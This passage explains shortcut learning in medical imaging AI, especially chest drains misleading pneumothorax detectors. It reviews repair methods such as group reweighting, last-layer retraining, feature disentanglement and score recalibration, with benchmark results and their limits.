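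Another method changes the penalty instead of the data. Software calculates the average penalty for each group and gives more weight to the groups where it has been highest, so the network can no longer keep its total penalty low by doing well only on the common groups. The network can still memorize the few films in a rare group, so developers also have to limit memorization, for example by stopping training early.

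Retraining only the last layer takes less computation. The developer freezes the rest of the network, collects a small set of films with equal numbers from all four groups, and trains a new last layer on them. The smallest group limits how many films the developer can use. This method assumes that the network has already learned to detect the disease but gives too much weight to the drain.

Finally, a developer can try to strip the shortcut from the network's features. In the adversarial version, a second classifier tries to tell from the features whether the patient has a drain, while training adjusts the features to make that harder without losing the disease. A related method, called feature disentanglement, splits the features into two parts, z₁ for the disease and z₂ for the drain, and trains the network to minimize

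L = ½(L_disease + L_drain) + λD(z₁, z₂)

D measures how much the two parts depend on each other, and λ sets how heavily that counts.

All four methods need labels for the shortcut, and they work poorly when misleading cases are very rare. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested several of them on tissue images from two hospitals, with 98% of the healthy images from one and 98% of the cancer images from the other. The 800 training images included only eight of each misleading kind. Accuracy in the worst group was 9% before any repair, 23% after retraining the last layer and 54% after giving the worst group more weight. The last-layer method had to reuse training images, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. The validation set contained just two images of each misleading kind, too few to show reliably which settings worked best.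 The study also tried to label the groups automatically by clustering heat maps, but the labels were too poor to use on these images.

### A benchmark of feature disentanglement

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared adversarial training and three measures of dependence, each with and without balanced data. They used three datasets:

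- chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex;
- retinal scans, where the task was to detect deposits called drusen and the shortcut was an artificial filter that imitated noise from the scanner;
- handwritten digits, where the task was to separate low digits from high ones and the shortcut was the thickness of the stroke.

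The shortcut matched the label in 95% of the training images but only 5% of the images in the hardest test. The table gives AUCs for some of the methods, how accurately a simple classifier could predict sex from the features meant for the disease (50% is guessing), and the training time on X-rays.

| Method | X-rays, original test | X-rays, link reversed | Retinal scans, link reversed | Sex predicted from disease features | Minutes |
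|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
| Balanced data | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial training | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and balanced data | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |

Distance correlation, a measure of dependence, worked well only with balanced data. Mutual information, another such measure, worked without balanced data but took far longer to train. On the digits, it took over eight hours, compared with three minutes for distance correlation with balanced data.

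On X-rays, balancing the data worked about as well as the best of the more elaborate methods, since the differences were smaller than the variation between training runs. The disease features still encoded the patient's sex, which Müller and Berens consider a drawback of balancing. But a network can encode sex without using it to predict disease, and this one's AUC fell by only 0.04 when the link between sex and disease was reversed. The remaining information could matter if someone later retrained the last layer on unbalanced data.

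These repairs help most when the shortcut is strongly linked to the label. On the digits, no method helped much until the shortcut matched the label in more than 85% of training images, though on X-rays several methods already helped at 70%.

### Repairing the drain shortcut

Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, repaired a pneumothorax model and tested it at other hospitals. A clinician who suspected drains were a shortcut asked a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs programs, to build a model that didn't depend on them. The training films came from ChestX-ray14, which has no drain labels, so the agent first trained a drain detector on a small labeled set. It then balanced the four groups and used adversarial training and some general methods for preventing overfitting.

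After the repair, the AUC on films without drains rose from 0.873 to 0.963 in a collection from Hanoi and from 0.701 to 0.898 in one from Nagoya. The share of the model's false alarms that were on films with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains played no part.

This is encouraging because the improvement appeared in untreated patients at hospitals that had supplied no training films. But the agent changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from removing the shortcut. The repaired model is also not a very good detector. According to the user guide the agent wrote, it detects about 68% of pneumothoraces on films without drains at its default threshold, and 55% in patients with drains, a group for which it is not validated.

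### Recalibrating the scores

Kina and Petersen corrected the network's scores without changing the network itself. They see the drain shortcut as a calibration problem. Ordinary training rewards scores that match how common the disease is within each group the network can recognize. In the example of 1,000 films, 75% of patients with drains have pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without. If the lungs are hard to read, the network's score will tend toward 0.75 when it detects a drain and 0.25 when it doesn't. Where drains and pneumothorax are unrelated, its scores will be too high for patients with drains and too low for those without.

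The remedy is to convert each score to what it would have been if the disease were equally common in both groups:

r′ = (π\*/π_g)r / [(π\*/π_g)r + ((1 − π\*)/(1 − π_g))(1 − r)]

Here r is the original score, π_g is the prevalence in the patient's group in the training data, and π\* is a single prevalence the developer chooses for all groups.

Suppose a patient with a collapsed lung and no drain scores 0.4, and a patient with a drain but no collapsed lung scores 0.6. The model has ranked them the wrong way round. With π\* set to 0.5, the first patient's new score is

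(0.5/0.25 × 0.4) / (0.5/0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5/0.75 × 0.6) = 0.8/1.2 = 0.67

The same calculation with π_g = 0.75 lowers the second patient's score to 0.33, so the ranking is now correct.

Kina and Petersen estimated the correction from validation films, separately for patients with and without drains. The table shows AUCs averaged over ten training runs on CheXpert films.

| Model | Drain and disease agree | Drain and disease disagree |
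|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.995 | 0.226 |
| Last layer retrained | 0.806 | 0.452 |
| Ordinary network, recalibrated | about 0.73 | about 0.73 |

The fall from 0.995 to 0.73 happened because recalibration removed most of the network's reliance on the drain, which had indicated the right answer in those cases. It doesn't mean the network became worse at reading lungs. Kina and Petersen conclude that the main fault was in how the network's last layers combined the real signs of pneumothorax with the drain.

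However, the formula never changes the order of two patients who both have drains or both lack them. In an emergency department where nobody has been treated yet, the recalibrated model would therefore rank patients as before. Their scores would all be higher, so at a fixed threshold the model would catch more collapsed lungs but also raise more false alarms. The department could get the same result by lowering the original model's threshold.

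The correction can also go too far. After recalibration, a classifier built on the foundation model MedImageInsight seemed to count a drain as evidence against the diagnosis. Its AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.89 on images with only the drain or only the disease, but fell from 0.90 to 0.73 on images with both or neither.

To use this method, a hospital would need to know whether each new patient has a drain. A person or software could check, but software makes mistakes. The detector that labeled the CheXpert films had an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. If such a detector wrongly found a drain in the untreated patient above, the formula would lower the score from 0.40 to 0.18 instead of raising it to 0.67.

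The evidence is also limited. The test set had 100 films, 25 from each group, so an AUC of 0.73 in either column has a margin of error of about ±0.14. Repeating the training doesn't reduce that uncertainty. The researchers selected the training films to create the 75% link, whereas a hospital would have to estimate the link in its own data and watch for changes. However, the result was similar in a second collection, where the AUC for cases of disagreement rose from 0.50 to 0.73.

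Correcting for a shortcut also changes what a score means. If the original model was well calibrated at the training hospital, 40% of untreated patients there with a score of 0.4 had pneumothorax, and a corrected score of 0.67 would overstate their risk. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study that trained 3,456 chest X-ray networks, found a similar conflict with demographic shortcuts. Among networks that judged whether a film showed nothing wrong, those with more equal error rates across age groups tended to have less equal calibration (a correlation of −0.85).

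### What a successful repair proves

A developer can verify a repair for a shortcut that someone has named and labeled, but this does not show whether the model uses other shortcuts. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticizes the usual tests for this limitation and warns that removing one shortcut can lead a model to exploit another.

In *MIMM-X*, Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025) compared repairing one of two shortcuts with repairing both. They trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays chosen so that age and sex were both strongly linked to the diagnosis. On test images with both links reversed, an unrepaired network was right 43% of the time. Networks repaired for only age or only sex averaged 51%, about the same as guessing. Balancing the data for both raised accuracy to 70%, as did the researchers' own method, which separates several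 shortcuts from the disease at once. Both approaches require the developer to name every shortcut in advance.

Each extra yes-or-no shortcut also makes the data harder to balance, because it doubles the number of groups. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) points out that the groups soon become too small to be representative.

Removing only some of a model's shortcuts can harm some patients. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proved this for a simple model in which the disease and each shortcut add to or subtract from a score. Suppose real signs of a collapsed lung count for 2 points, a drain for 3 and the scanner for 2, and the model is right when the total for the correct answer is above zero. An untreated patient has no drain, which subtracts 3 points, but if the film comes from the scanner used for most sick patients, the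 total is 2 − 3 + 2 = 1 and the model detects the collapsed lung. If the developer removes the scanner shortcut, the total falls to 2 − 3 = −1 and the model misses it. The worst case still improves, from −3 to −1, because some patients had both shortcuts against them. Alavi saw the same pattern in deep networks trained on everyday pictures with added shortcuts.

Alavi also derived an upper limit on a repaired model's error rate, based partly on how often its answer changes when someone edits the shortcut in an image. The limit covers only the kinds of edit the developer tested. Analyzing the training data alone cannot extend it to every shortcut, because two explanations can fit the same data but differ on which feature will remain reliable elsewhere. To choose between them, a developer needs information from outside the data, such as a clinician's knowledge that doctors insert a drain after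 the diagnosis.
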